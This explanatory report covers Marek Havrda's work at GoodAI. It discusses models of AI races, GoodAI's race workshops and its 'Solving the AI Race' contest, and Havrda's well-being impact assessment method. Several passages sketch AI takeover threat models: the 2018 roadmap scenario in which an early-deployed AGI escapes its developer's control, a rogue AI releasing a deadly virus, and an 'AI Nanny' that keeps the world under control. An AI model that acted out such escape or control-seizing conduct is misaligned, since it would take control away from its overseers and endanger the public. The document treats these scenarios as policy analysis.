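# Marek Havrda and GoodAI on AI races, impact assessment and Czech AI policy

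## Who Marek Havrda is, what GoodAI is, and why an AI race is thought dangerous

Marek Havrda is a Czech policy specialist who works on impact assessment, the structured study of what a law or programme is likely to do before a government adopts it, or of what it did once in force. From 2016 he led work on AI policy and social impacts at GoodAI, a Prague company that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at human level or above. While he was there, GoodAI studied how to keep developers from racing one another to AGI at the expense of safety, and Havrda proposed ways to measure how AI affects people's well-being. In early 2022 he became deputy minister for European affairs in the Czech government.

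### Havrda's career

Havrda came to AI from public administration. At the European Commission he worked on impact assessments in health and consumer protection, and on applying behavioural economics (the study of how people actually choose, rather than how they would if perfectly rational) to policy design. According to Prague Summit's *Marek Havrda*, a speaker biography from his time as deputy minister, he also led the impact assessment for a major bill at the Czech Ministry of Finance, advised the Ministry of Education on EU structural funds, and earned a doctorate in sociology at Charles University in Prague.

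He returned to the Czech Republic in 2012. A 2018 conference biography, *Marek Havrda*, still describes him as being on long-term personal leave from the Commission, and mentions neopas.com, a start-up that tried to combine behavioural science with information technology. He also co-founded Schola Empirica, an organisation for evidence-based education.

Since 2014, according to Prague Summit, Havrda has sat on the board that checks impact assessments for the Czech government. Ministries attach assessment reports to some of their draft laws, and the board advises the government's Legislative Council on whether each report is good enough. The board has existed since November 2011, and its reach is modest. According to its own account, Komise RIA's *Jednání pracovní komise Legislativní rady vlády pro hodnocení dopadů regulace*, only 16 of 54 bills came with a full report in 2025. The board considered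 eight bills, backed six subject to comments, and recommended sending two back for reworking. When Havrda began to think about AI, he already knew this kind of work, which involves asking how a proposed measure will affect people and how anyone would know.

Havrda was a strategy adviser at GoodAI and later its director of AI policy and social impact. The company announced his departure in *New Horizons* on 3 February 2022, crediting him with an impact-assessment approach to AI governance. It expected him to work on climate, environment and digital governance in his new post. As deputy minister he helped coordinate Czech positions on EU policy and supported the country's presidency of the Council of the EU, which began that July.

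It is not clear how long he held the post or what he does now. Martin Dvořák replaced Mikuláš Bek as minister for European affairs in May 2023, as Brno Daily's *President Pavel appoints New Education and Europe Ministers* (2023) reported. A new government under Andrej Babiš held its first meeting on 15 December 2025, according to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Andrej Babiš's government appoints its First Deputy Prime Minister* (2025). The Government of the Czech Republic's list of ministers for 2026 has no minister for European affairs, so the job Havrda took in 2022 probably no longer exists in its old form.

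### GoodAI

Marek Rosa, a Czech video game developer, founded GoodAI in 2014 with his own money and was still its chief executive when Havrda left. The company did research towards AGI, which it also calls general AI, and built AI applications. It founded a separate body, the AI Roadmap Institute, to draw "roadmaps", diagrams of possible futures that show the states of affairs, the decisions open to each actor and the outcomes of those decisions. The institute later held GoodAI's workshops on avoiding an AI race.

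Havrda focused on the long term. His talk on general AI for ITAPA, a Slovak technology conference, started with jobs and went on to social cohesion and democracy. The abstract, in ITAPA's *Marek Havrda*, relies on Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He concluded that people should discuss the options before they arrive.

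GoodAI, a start-up that wanted to build AGI, was in the slightly odd position of competing in the race it worried about. Its staff therefore had some feel for the pressures on developers, but the company also had an interest in everyone else slowing down.

### A model of the race

An AI race is a competition to build powerful AI first, in which developers may neglect safety or break agreements to gain time. Even if every developer would prefer to work carefully, each might cut corners because it expects the others to.

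*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a small game-theory problem, and GoodAI's work on races builds on it. The paper was first a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and a journal version followed in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is the winner's safety level, s; otherwise there is a disaster. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

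If a rival succeeds, a team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with enmity 0 does not care who builds the AI, so long as it works. At enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. Skimping on safety can win the race when μ is small, but it gains little when μ is large, because capability then decides the race.

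Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, so the lead is 0.2. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader picks safety s, winning is worth just under s − 0.2 to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth s × (1 − e), where s is the chance that the leader's AI works and 1 − e, with e standing for enmity, is what the follower gets if it does. The two are equal when s = 0.2/e. The follower does better by undercutting only when s is above that level, because below it the extra danger outweighs the gain from winning. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is its lead divided by enmity,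 up to a maximum of 1, which is the formula in the report.

At enmity 1, that gives the leader a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster. At enmity 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5 in the second case, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win, so the leader would have to return to 0.4. With no lead, the equilibrium safety level is zero.

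The other cases depend on what the teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), capped at 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The team weighs this gain against the added danger in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. If teams know their own capability but not the others', a team with capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks.

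With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might turn out to have:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

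Less enmity lowers the risk in every row where capabilities are the same, and adding three teams raises it. Surprisingly, the risk in the top row is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the danger grows as teams know more, but their results don't always support this. At enmity 0.5, the table shows less risk when everything is public than when each team knows only about itself. When skill matters more, public information becomes the riskier of the two. A secretive race goes badly only if all the teams happen to be weak, while an open one goes badly whenever the top two are close, which is much more likely than the first case if capabilities vary widely.

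Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk, either. With private knowledge, enmity of 0.5 and μ increased to 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, sharing discoveries and steering research towards approaches where taking risks gives little advantage. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they write. They are more cautious about secrecy, because hiding capabilities also makes agreements harder to reach.

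I would not read any of the percentages as a forecast, because nobody has measured enmity or μ for real developers.

The link between precautions and disaster is also an assumption. Armstrong and colleagues defined safety so that a team with no precautions is certain to fail and a team with a safety level of 0.5 fails half the time. The model can only show which changes raise or lower the risk, and under what conditions those effects reverse. Even these results hold only if precautions slow development and the first AI determines the outcome.

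### Replies to the model

The 2013 model fixes the number of teams in advance. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) treat it as an outcome of the contest. Their teams must pay for research whether or not they win, so only the most competitive enter. Because AGI is hard, the field is unlikely to be very large, which is mildly good news given the earlier results. Naudé and Dimitri still want governments to tax AI and use public procurement, which would shrink the prize and give teams a reason to cooperate. They also warn about intermediate prizes, which are rewards teams can collect on the way to AGI. These prizes raise the quality of research, but they also make it more likely that someone will find the dominant application, and so make public control more urgent.

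The 2013 model also leaves out time, since each team chooses only once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, divided the race into rounds. Careful developers spend resources on safety in each round and move at normal speed. Careless ones don't, and move faster, but they risk a disaster, and monitors may catch them and wipe out that round's gains. A third type starts out careful and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever is doing well, and recorded which type prevailed.

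The answer depends on how far off the finish is. When it is near, the prize outweighs everything else and copying does not help, because one careful opening round is enough to lose. Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Everyone is then better off with careful development once the risk of disaster from carelessness passes about 33%, but imitation favours careful development only above about 78%. Between those figures, imitation favours carelessness even though care would be better for everyone. At a risk of 75%, careless developers made up 81% of the population in the long run; at 90% they almost disappeared. Below 33%, Han and colleagues count speed as the better outcome for all and warn against over-regulation, a conclusion that depends heavily on how much harm one assumes a "disaster" would do.

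When the finish is distant, the copying strategy does well even if monitoring is poor. This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable their rivals are, while players in Han and colleagues' model learn how carefully their rivals behaved, which is what an agreement on safety would need. A policy of openness could be designed to reveal how carefully teams behave without revealing much about their capabilities, though in practice the two may be hard to separate.

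Han and colleagues draw one further lesson: announcing that AGI is about to arrive may itself speed up the race and erode precautions.

By 2025 the debate had turned to whether racing benefits the racer. Those who want democratic states to race for AGI expect the winner to gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In the terms of the 2013 model, they put enmity close to 1. Critics answer that racing would add new dangers, including nuclear instability, and leave too little time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. If they are right about that, a rival's success would be less harmful than supporters of a race assume, and governments are acting on too high an estimate of enmity. The critics propose international cooperation instead, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. Armstrong and colleagues had also allowed for cooperation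 in 2013, suggesting that teams who trust one another could agree to leave the equilibrium.

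## GoodAI's race workshops, scenarios and prize contest, 2017–2018

GoodAI's own work on the AI race began on 29 May 2017, when six people met at the company's head office in Prague: Havrda, Olga Afanasjeva and Martin Poliak of GoodAI, Jan Feyereisl of GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute, Martin Holec of Masaryk University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. All six jointly signed the report that followed, *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), so nobody can tell which of its ideas came from Havrda.

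The six shared the worry behind the 2013 race model. They also expected the winner to take everything, because the first AGI might improve so fast that others would struggle to catch up. They called their report "step 0".

### The Prague roadmaps

The group used two kinds of roadmap. One covers the years before anyone has AGI and is a vertical timeline of successive situations. Around each situation, the group placed the actors who matter most at that point, what they might do, and what adds to the risk.

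The other is a branching diagram in which each node is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. It starts with an imaginary company, C1, building the first AGI. Green, orange and red mark good, middling and bad outcomes. GoodAI drew this one before the workshop.

The group struggled with timescale early on because a roadmap with near-term milestones looks very different from a long-term one, yet each depends on the other. Participants suggested using probabilities instead of picking a date, and asked what a roadmap would look like given a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance of it arriving in 15 to 400 years.

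Developers also disagree about when AGI will arrive. If people keep announcing that it is near and it doesn't come, investors and safety researchers stop believing them and may then underestimate the danger of a rogue actor deploying an unsafe system.

A race also looks different to a government than to a start-up, so the group recommended drawing the same race from several positions to uncover risks that a single view would miss. When they worked through the dilemmas of different actors, they often found that cooperation would spread safety measures and make the race somewhat less intense.

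They wanted cooperation to start where little is at stake, for example with companies training talent together or safety researchers working with industry. Problems such as making AI systems interpretable matter today and will matter for AGI, so developers can work on them together even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Safety research would be open, and alliances would admit new members gradually, so that trust could build before anyone risked much.

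That trust might not last. Han and colleagues' later simulations suggest that a history of small favours may matter little near the end of a race.

The most original proposal is an anonymous "AI safety helpline". A developer worried about its system may not want to ask for advice, because competitors could learn what it is building. The helpline would let it ask without giving its name or describing its project. This could reach unknown developers whom no treaty would cover. But it would only help developers who don't know which precautions to take, not those who skip them to save time. Anonymity would also be hard to combine with the alliances, whose members need to see one another being careful.

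Citing the 2013 model, Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that some forms of cooperation might seem sensible and still make development less safe.

### Tokyo: avoid the race or manage it?

GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute held another workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. The 14 listed participants include Ó hÉigeartaigh, the investor Jaan Tallinn and several Japanese AI researchers, but not Havrda.

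Some of them doubted that anyone should try to avoid a race, arguing that competition focuses people and brings out the best solutions, while too much compromise can produce something nobody wanted. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up the workshop for GoodAI, concluded that the aim was to guide or manage the race. They said they would look for a better name than "AI Race Avoidance" for the contest they were planning.

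The Tokyo participants were also less sure what kind of race they were dealing with. They provisionally assumed that companies in 2017 were competing for talent and for slightly better narrow AI, that no single winner would dominate this competition, and that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race might begin in perhaps 15 years. They also considered alternatives to each assumption, such as a future of many specialised systems in which power stays spread out. Besides the neglect of safety, they saw a second danger, that a few people might keep the benefits of AI for themselves even if AGI were perfectly safe.

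One of their suggestions was to aim for a future in which it is "okay to come second", which in the terms of the 2013 model means less enmity between teams. They left open the harder question of how to make a company or a state comfortable with second place.

Rosa and colleagues worried a good deal about excessive regulation. They wanted to avoid "fearmongering", and argued that if rules become unacceptable, developers may ignore them and risk the penalties, much as bans on alcohol or gambling drive both underground. A badly designed law does carry that risk, but Rosa and colleagues worked for a company that such a law would restrict.

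### The contest

Both workshops helped GoodAI prepare the second round of its General AI Challenge. The Prague group had planned two prizes. An expert jury would award one to the most promising ideas, and industry leaders would then award the other, choosing from the jury's top ten and any other ideas they liked. The business prize would have been useful, because a plan to restrain AI companies will achieve little if none of them will accept it.

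It was dropped, and the round ran with a single panel from 18 January to 18 May 2018 under the name "Solving the AI Race". GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists five criteria, which judges scored from 0 to 3: impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. Acceptance meant how likely the actors involved were to agree to the idea, so the judges now had to guess what industry would have said. None of the criteria required evidence that a plan had worked anywhere.

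GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* lists the judges as three academics (Danit Gal, Roman Yampolskiy and Virginia Dignum), Rodolfo Rosini of the investment firm Zeroth.ai, and Rosa. The round drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. GoodAI's staff read all the submissions and gave the judges an anonymised shortlist. According to Rosa's *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018), the judges scored the shortlisted entries independently before adding up the results.

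Three entries won $3,000 each and three won $2,000 each, for a total of $15,000. GoodAI's results page also lists David Klimek as a fourth $3,000 winner, then lists him again among the runners-up. The first listing is almost certainly a copying error, because the biography under it is that of another winner, David Denkenberger, and a fourth $3,000 prize would have brought the total to $18,000.

The panel found that no entry was a complete, robust solution. GoodAI expected the next round to set measurable targets and test how robust the proposals were, which the ideas needed. It apparently never held that round, since its project overview, *General AI Challenge*, lists only two. The two rounds paid out $22,000 in total, a tiny sum next to the $5 million fund. In the first round, on machine learning, the jury chose no winner and split $7,000 among four finalists, according to GoodAI's *Round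 results*.

### Aldana: which game are the states playing?

In *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), Ehrik Aldana, one of the $3,000 winners, expects governments to take control of advanced AI, with the United States and China leading. Aldana asks when two such rivals would keep an agreement on safety.

The answer depends on how each side ranks four outcomes: both keep the agreement, both break it, or either side cheats alone. Aldana matches these rankings to four standard games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side is tempted to cheat, although both would be better off keeping the agreement. In Deadlock, both prefer not to cooperate. In Chicken, each wants to cheat, but the worst outcome is that both do. In a Stag Hunt, both sides like mutual cooperation best.

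Aldana then calculates the values from the states' beliefs about AI. In the Chicken example, each state thinks a joint project has a 90% chance of producing beneficial AI and a 10% chance of producing harmful AI, while a project run by either state alone has a 50% chance of each. Beneficial AI is worth 10, shared equally if it comes from the joint project, and harmful AI is worth −9 to each state. If both keep the agreement, each can expect 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6.

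A state that cheats adds a secret project worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5, raising its payoff to 4.1. Its rival bears the extra danger, and the rival's payoff drops to −0.9. If both cheat, the joint project disappears, each state faces danger from two separate projects, and each receives a payoff of −4.

The lower half of the table uses the same formulas with the cost of harmful AI raised from 9 to 11.

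| Cost of harmful AI | A state's choice | If the rival keeps the agreement | If the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Keep it | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| 9 | Cheat | 4.1 | −4.0 |
| 11 | Keep it | 3.4 | −2.1 |
| 11 | Cheat | 2.9 | −6.0 |

At a cost of 9, a side gains by cheating on an honest rival, but at 11 it never gains by cheating. A fairly small change in how dangerous leaders believe AI to be can therefore decide whether an agreement holds, so Aldana suggests persuading the public and elites that the risks could be catastrophic. GoodAI gave this strategy a top prize, though its own workshop report, by Rosa and colleagues, had warned against frightening people and might have discouraged it.

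The theory is flawed in its most hopeful case, the Stag Hunt. In a true Stag Hunt, a state wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to do the same, which is why reassurance matters. But in Aldana's numerical example, each state does better by cooperating even when the other cheats (−4.91 against −10.1 for one, −7.49 against −10.4 for the other), which makes the negotiators' task much easier than Aldana describes. The formulas also let a state that cheats keep its full share of the joint benefits, as if cheating were never detected.

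Aldana acknowledges that the theory covers only two actors and leaves out repeated interactions, and that states could hardly quantify their own beliefs. The theory is more useful for identifying what would have to change than for predicting what the United States or China will do.

### Turchin and Denkenberger: what about everyone else's AI?

Most safety research aims to make one AI safe, which doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger call such work local and look for global solutions, which would cover every AI on Earth. They sort these solutions by how many advanced AIs there would be.

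The first option is to have no AI. Governments could ban it or restrict something its developers need, such as chip factories, of which there were about 200 in the world. (The comparison with alcohol is weak here, since chips, unlike alcohol, can't be made at home.) But Turchin and Denkenberger think that enough computers to develop AI probably exist already and that only a powerful global authority could enforce a ban. They reject the whole category as "immoral and ineffective".

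With one AI, the first system prevents any others. It might be an "AI Nanny", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea of a system somewhat smarter than people that keeps the world under control while they work out how to go further safely. Critics reply that making the nanny safe would require solving nearly all the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve. A country that plans to use its AI to shut down everyone else's also gives its rivals a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

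If there were many AIs, they would monitor one another, much as an immune system stops a single cell from growing without limit. A rogue AI would face the combined intelligence of the rest. It might still release a deadly virus before the others could react, and Turchin and Denkenberger don't know whether such a balance would last.

In the last group, humans become part of the AI through brain implants, simulated brains, or companies and states that gradually turn into AI systems. A more powerful AI could then emerge inside the system and no longer need the humans.

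They think the most likely route is gradual, with several large companies using AI to improve themselves. That is closer to a forecast than a solution, and they still worry about a rogue system inside a company and an AI cold war between states. But the distinction between local and global provides a good test for any plan to slow a race, which is to ask what happens to the developer who doesn't join.

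Yampolskiy invited the entrants to submit their work to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) published a later version of the entry there, titled *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*.

### Worley: a professional body for AGI

Gordon Worley, a runner-up, proposed that the industry regulate itself. Worley posted a version of the proposal that October as *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*. It describes a voluntary body like those that set standards for American doctors and engineers or European advertisers. The AGI body could certify safety work, inspect companies, share discoveries among them and impose penalties agreed by contract.

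Worley works out how large those penalties would have to be, using an example in which two companies each spend $1 trillion on AGI and the market is worth $4 trillion. If one finishes first, it takes the whole market and makes a profit of $3 trillion, while the other loses $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes a profit of $1 trillion.

Suppose the two companies agree to go carefully and tie. If one company keeps its word, the other makes $3 trillion by secretly racing, instead of $1 trillion. If one company races, the other makes $1 trillion by racing too, instead of losing $1 trillion. Racing is worth an extra $2 trillion either way, so the penalty for it has to be higher than that.

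A voluntary association probably could not collect a fine twice as large as the profit from an honest tie. Worley accepts that several kinds of penalty would have to work together, and that states might have to enforce some of them.

Another difficulty is that each company would make $1 trillion whether both cooperate or both race. The harm from unsafe AGI falls mostly on other people, so neither company has a financial reason to join a body that could fine it. Worley's examples suggest that the threat of government regulation might change that, since advertisers regulate themselves partly to keep governments from doing it. Self-regulation would then depend on a credible threat of regulation, which GoodAI was hoping to see less of. Worley also lists ways the body could backfire, such as shutting out qualified researchers or making AGI look safer than it is.

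Morris Stuttard, a screenwriter, and Anastasia Slabukho, a writing student, also focused on the AI profession and proposed an AI engineers' guild. Klimek, a business consultant, contributed a framework for managing the risks of AI and AGI. The remaining $3,000 prize went to Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer working on brain-inspired AGI, for an entry on mitigating the problems of the AI race.

### One path through the 2018 roadmap

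That September, GoodAI returned to the imaginary company C1 in *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018). The new roadmap has three scenarios: a race that produces dangerous AGI, a race in which developers take safety seriously, and a slow transition from narrow AI.

In the first, C1 has built an AGI while its rivals are still working on theirs. It deploys the system before finishing the safety tests because it fears they will catch up, and it loses control of the system. If the AGI then improves itself too fast for its developers to follow, humanity loses its influence over the future. If it improves more slowly, there is time to respond. The AGI disrupts the economy, the people it hurts demand action, and C1 joins a safety consortium that brings the system back under control. The consortium may then rebuild a powerful and safe AGI in the open.

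C1's mistake is deploying early, but the outcome depends on how fast the AGI improves, which nobody in the scenario chooses. The roadmap gives no odds for the two branches, although the Prague group had suggested using probabilities. Anyone actually in C1's position therefore couldn't use the roadmap to judge how risky early deployment would be.

GoodAI concluded that collaboration and some kind of safety consortium are among the keys to avoiding disaster. This is plausible, but the roadmap is poor evidence for it. The consortium rescues the world in the first scenario because GoodAI drew it that way. Someone else could draw a scenario in which the consortium forms too late, or falls apart once its members see a chance to get ahead. GoodAI admitted that finding the right incentives to cooperate was still one of the biggest problems.

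The company also had something in common with the imaginary C1. Rosa's biography, in the post announcing the contest winners, said he worked daily on general AI based on recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly makes itself better. This process gets out of hand in the first scenario. Turchin and Denkenberger had listed stigmatising such research, as campaigners had stigmatised landmines, among possible ways to make a race safer. To its credit, the panel still chose them as winners.

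### Cooperation among developers in 2026

By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were talking publicly about slowing down, and they ran into competition law, an obstacle that appears in neither workshop report. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal deal between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

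The suit's claims are only allegations, but they make some of the 2018 proposals look riskier for the companies involved. Worley's two firms agree to finish together and split a $4 trillion market, which an antitrust lawyer might well call a cartel. The Prague group's first steps, such as open safety research, look less risky because they don't require anyone to delay a product. Rosa and colleagues had worried that governments would interfere too much with developers. Amodei's request suggests that developers may need a government's help before they can cooperate at all.

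On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). They suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

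The Prague group wanted to begin with low stakes and build trust, while Altman and Brockman would begin with capability, which competitors care about most. Their plan does at least specify a number, which GoodAI had hoped to get from its next round. Labs that refused to sign could carry on as before. Enforcing the plan would require labs to reveal how capable their models are as well as how careful the labs are, and the 2013 model gives some reason for caution about revealing capability.

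## Havrda's proposals for measuring the effects of AI on people

GoodAI's workshops and contest dealt with developers and governments, while Havrda's published work is mostly about the people who use AI systems or are affected by them. His most complete proposal for measuring these effects is a 2020 paper with Bogdana Rakova, who was then working on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture.

By 2020, researchers had counted 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, and a survey of 36 documents had found eight recurring themes, such as privacy and fairness. But a company can endorse all eight without changing its products. In *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, Havrda and Rakova (2020) suggest an "enhanced well-being impact assessment" for AI systems, similar to the impact assessments that governments carry out on new laws.

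They take their definition of well-being from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic and social statistics. The definition covers people's current living conditions and quality of life, how they feel about their lives, and the natural, economic, human and social resources that will sustain well-being in future.

### From principles to measures

The paper's example is an imaginary multinational, Company X, which is developing an AI assistant for parents. The assistant suggests games, texts to read aloud and online content for children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular, but it fears parents might spend less time with their children or the children might become addicted to screens.

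Company X first works out whom the assistant will affect and whom to consult. It brings in regulators, the local government, nurseries, kindergartens, civil society groups and parents in the city where it plans a pilot. These groups do not include the children, so presumably the parents and nurseries speak for them. With these groups, the company lists the possible good and bad effects and chooses a measure for each. The measures form a dashboard, which the company uses before release to anticipate problems and afterwards to see what is happening. It keeps asking the same groups whether the list of effects still makes sense, since some effects will be ones that nobody predicted.

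Havrda and Rakova suggest measures for each of the eight principles. They don't apply the example of the assistant to all of them, so the examples in the last column of the table were made up for this report.

| Principle | Havrda and Rakova's examples | A question for the parents' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Do users know which data the system collects? Does it keep only what it needs? | Do parents know whether it stores recordings of their children? |
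| Accountability | Do developers document their work, and does the system log what it does? | Can an auditor find out why it suggested a certain video? |
| Safety and security | An index of technical and organisational safeguards; how safe people feel | What happens if the content filter fails? |
| Transparency and explainability | Do users know what the system's objective is? | Do parents know if it tries to maximise screen time? |
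| Fairness and non-discrimination | Do the training data represent the population? Do users feel discriminated against? | Do the suggestions suit families who speak a minority language? |
| Human control | How easily can users opt out or reach a human reviewer? Is the system addictive? | Can parents turn off online content without losing the rest? |
| Human values | Life satisfaction, emotions, inequality | Do families enjoy their time together more? |
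| Professional responsibility | The assessment as a whole | Does the company discuss long-term effects with nurseries? |

Some of these measures track what happens to people, but others track only what people believe or whether the company keeps good records. Havrda and Rakova suggest measuring how safe people feel around self-driving cars, for instance, but people may feel safe around an unsafe car. The last row is almost circular, because a company would meet the principle largely by carrying out the assessment.

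A dashboard also can't show how to weigh its measures against each other. If the assistant gets children reading more, but only by collecting more data about their families, Company X still has to decide whether the reading or the privacy matters more. Havrda and Rakova leave such trade-offs to future research. The assessment itself can create a trade-off with privacy, since it requires a lot of data about people's lives.

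### Who would run the tests

Few companies could do all this alone, because it takes money, expertise in many fields and contact with people who see the product differently. Havrda and Rakova therefore want governments or non-profit bodies to help build a shared testing system and let companies use it for free. The system would help a company decide which data to gather, how often, and how to analyse them. Possible backers include the OECD, consumer organisations and IEEE, an international engineers' association that publishes technical standards. Companies would have to trust whoever held their data.

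Using the system would be voluntary, and at first only the company would see the results. This would make companies more willing to join, but those that expect bad results could still stay away. Private results would also do little for a company's reputation, which is one of the main reasons Havrda and Rakova give for joining. Their other reasons are better. A company could discover harm during a pilot, and it would be better prepared if a law later required it to understand its risks.

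But confidential results would help little in an AI race, because developers couldn't use them to check how careful their rivals had been.

### Separating the assistant's effect from other causes

If families read together more after the assistant is introduced, the increase may be due to the assistant or to a new reading campaign in schools. Havrda and Rakova propose estimating what would have happened without the system by observing people who didn't get it, a method taken from policy evaluation. Ideally, a company would give the system to some users at random and withhold it from others. Alternatively, it could release the system in only one of two similar regions and compare them.

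In a constructed example, shared reading rises from 40 to 46 minutes a day in the pilot city and from 41 to 44 in a similar city without the assistant. Looking only at the pilot city, the company would credit the assistant with 6 minutes. Comparing only the two cities' final figures would give 2 minutes. The method economists call difference-in-differences gives a better estimate by subtracting the second city's change from the pilot city's: (46 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 3 minutes.

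The estimate assumes that both cities would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. If the pilot city also opened a children's library that year, some of the 3 minutes may be due to the library. Surveying thousands more families wouldn't show how much, because there would still be only two cities. If parents in the second city also got the assistant, the estimate would probably understate its effect.

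The average can also mislead. If half the families read 8 minutes more because of the assistant and the other half read 2 minutes less, the average effect is still a gain of 3 minutes. If the second half are the disadvantaged families, the people Company X most wanted to help would be reading less, even though the dashboard showed an improvement. Havrda and Rakova list outside causes, spillovers and uneven effects among the problems an assessment must deal with, but don't explain how to handle each one.

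### An untested method

Havrda and Rakova offer their measures as illustrations and report no trial. They expect to validate the method once the shared testing system is running, but a government would want some evidence that the method works before paying for the system. A pilot in one city, applying a few measures to a real product, would be a cheaper way to start.

Companies can also game whatever they measure. If the dashboard counts minutes of reading, Company X could make the assistant suggest longer books, or count time when a story is open on a tablet but nobody is listening. Havrda and Rakova accept that "metrics inherently lead to gaming" and want people to review the measures regularly. Reviews will catch only the tricks that someone notices, so it matters who collects the data. Company X would find a survey by the nurseries harder to manipulate than the assistant's own logs.

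They generally reply that the method supplements other safeguards, such as ethical design, certification and codes of conduct. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much a company would gain by adding the assessment to what it already does. The clearest gain is over checklists, which, as Havrda and Rakova point out, don't provide for monitoring after release. A child's addiction to a screen, for example, might take months to develop.

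Effects on a whole society are much harder to measure. If recommendation algorithms change how a country argues about politics, people who never use them are affected too, so there is no clean comparison group. Havrda and Rakova concede that the causal links in such cases are unclear and leave social cohesion and democracy to future work. Havrda had emphasised both in his talk on general AI, so the method is weakest on some of the effects that concerned him most.

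### Work, citizens' assemblies and automation

In 2018, Havrda and his colleague Will Millership wrote about jobs in *The development of AI*, a post published by GoodAI. They expected AI to let three people do work that then took a medium-sized company, while millions of others lost their jobs within a few years. They suggested that governments might respond by paying for things people often do for free, such as talking to the elderly or reading to children.

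Taxes on wages would bring in less just as the state needed more. Havrda and Millership suggested a higher rate of value-added tax on goods made with little human labour, which would also encourage companies to keep their workers longer. They worried that welfare and tax reforms could make a country less competitive. Value-added tax harms competitiveness less than many taxes do, because countries charge it on imports and refund it on exports. A bigger problem is that customs officers can't tell how much human labour went into an imported phone.

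They also warned that retraining people to do simple coding might not help them for long, because machines were already automating it.

In an essay published two years later, *Artificial Intelligence's Role in Community Engagement within the Democratic Process*, Havrda (2020) proposes using AI to assess policy options for citizens' assemblies, which bring together about 100 randomly selected people to advise politicians. If a town had to choose between transport plans, an AI system would estimate how each plan would affect residents' well-being and summarise the results for the assembly. Members might notice effects that the system had missed, and developers could then improve it.

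Havrda rejects "robogov", the idea of handing government decisions to AI. Even a very strong AI could not predict with certainty how people and the physical world will behave. He thinks the public should debate those uncertainties, as well as choices between the economy and the environment or between one generation and the next.

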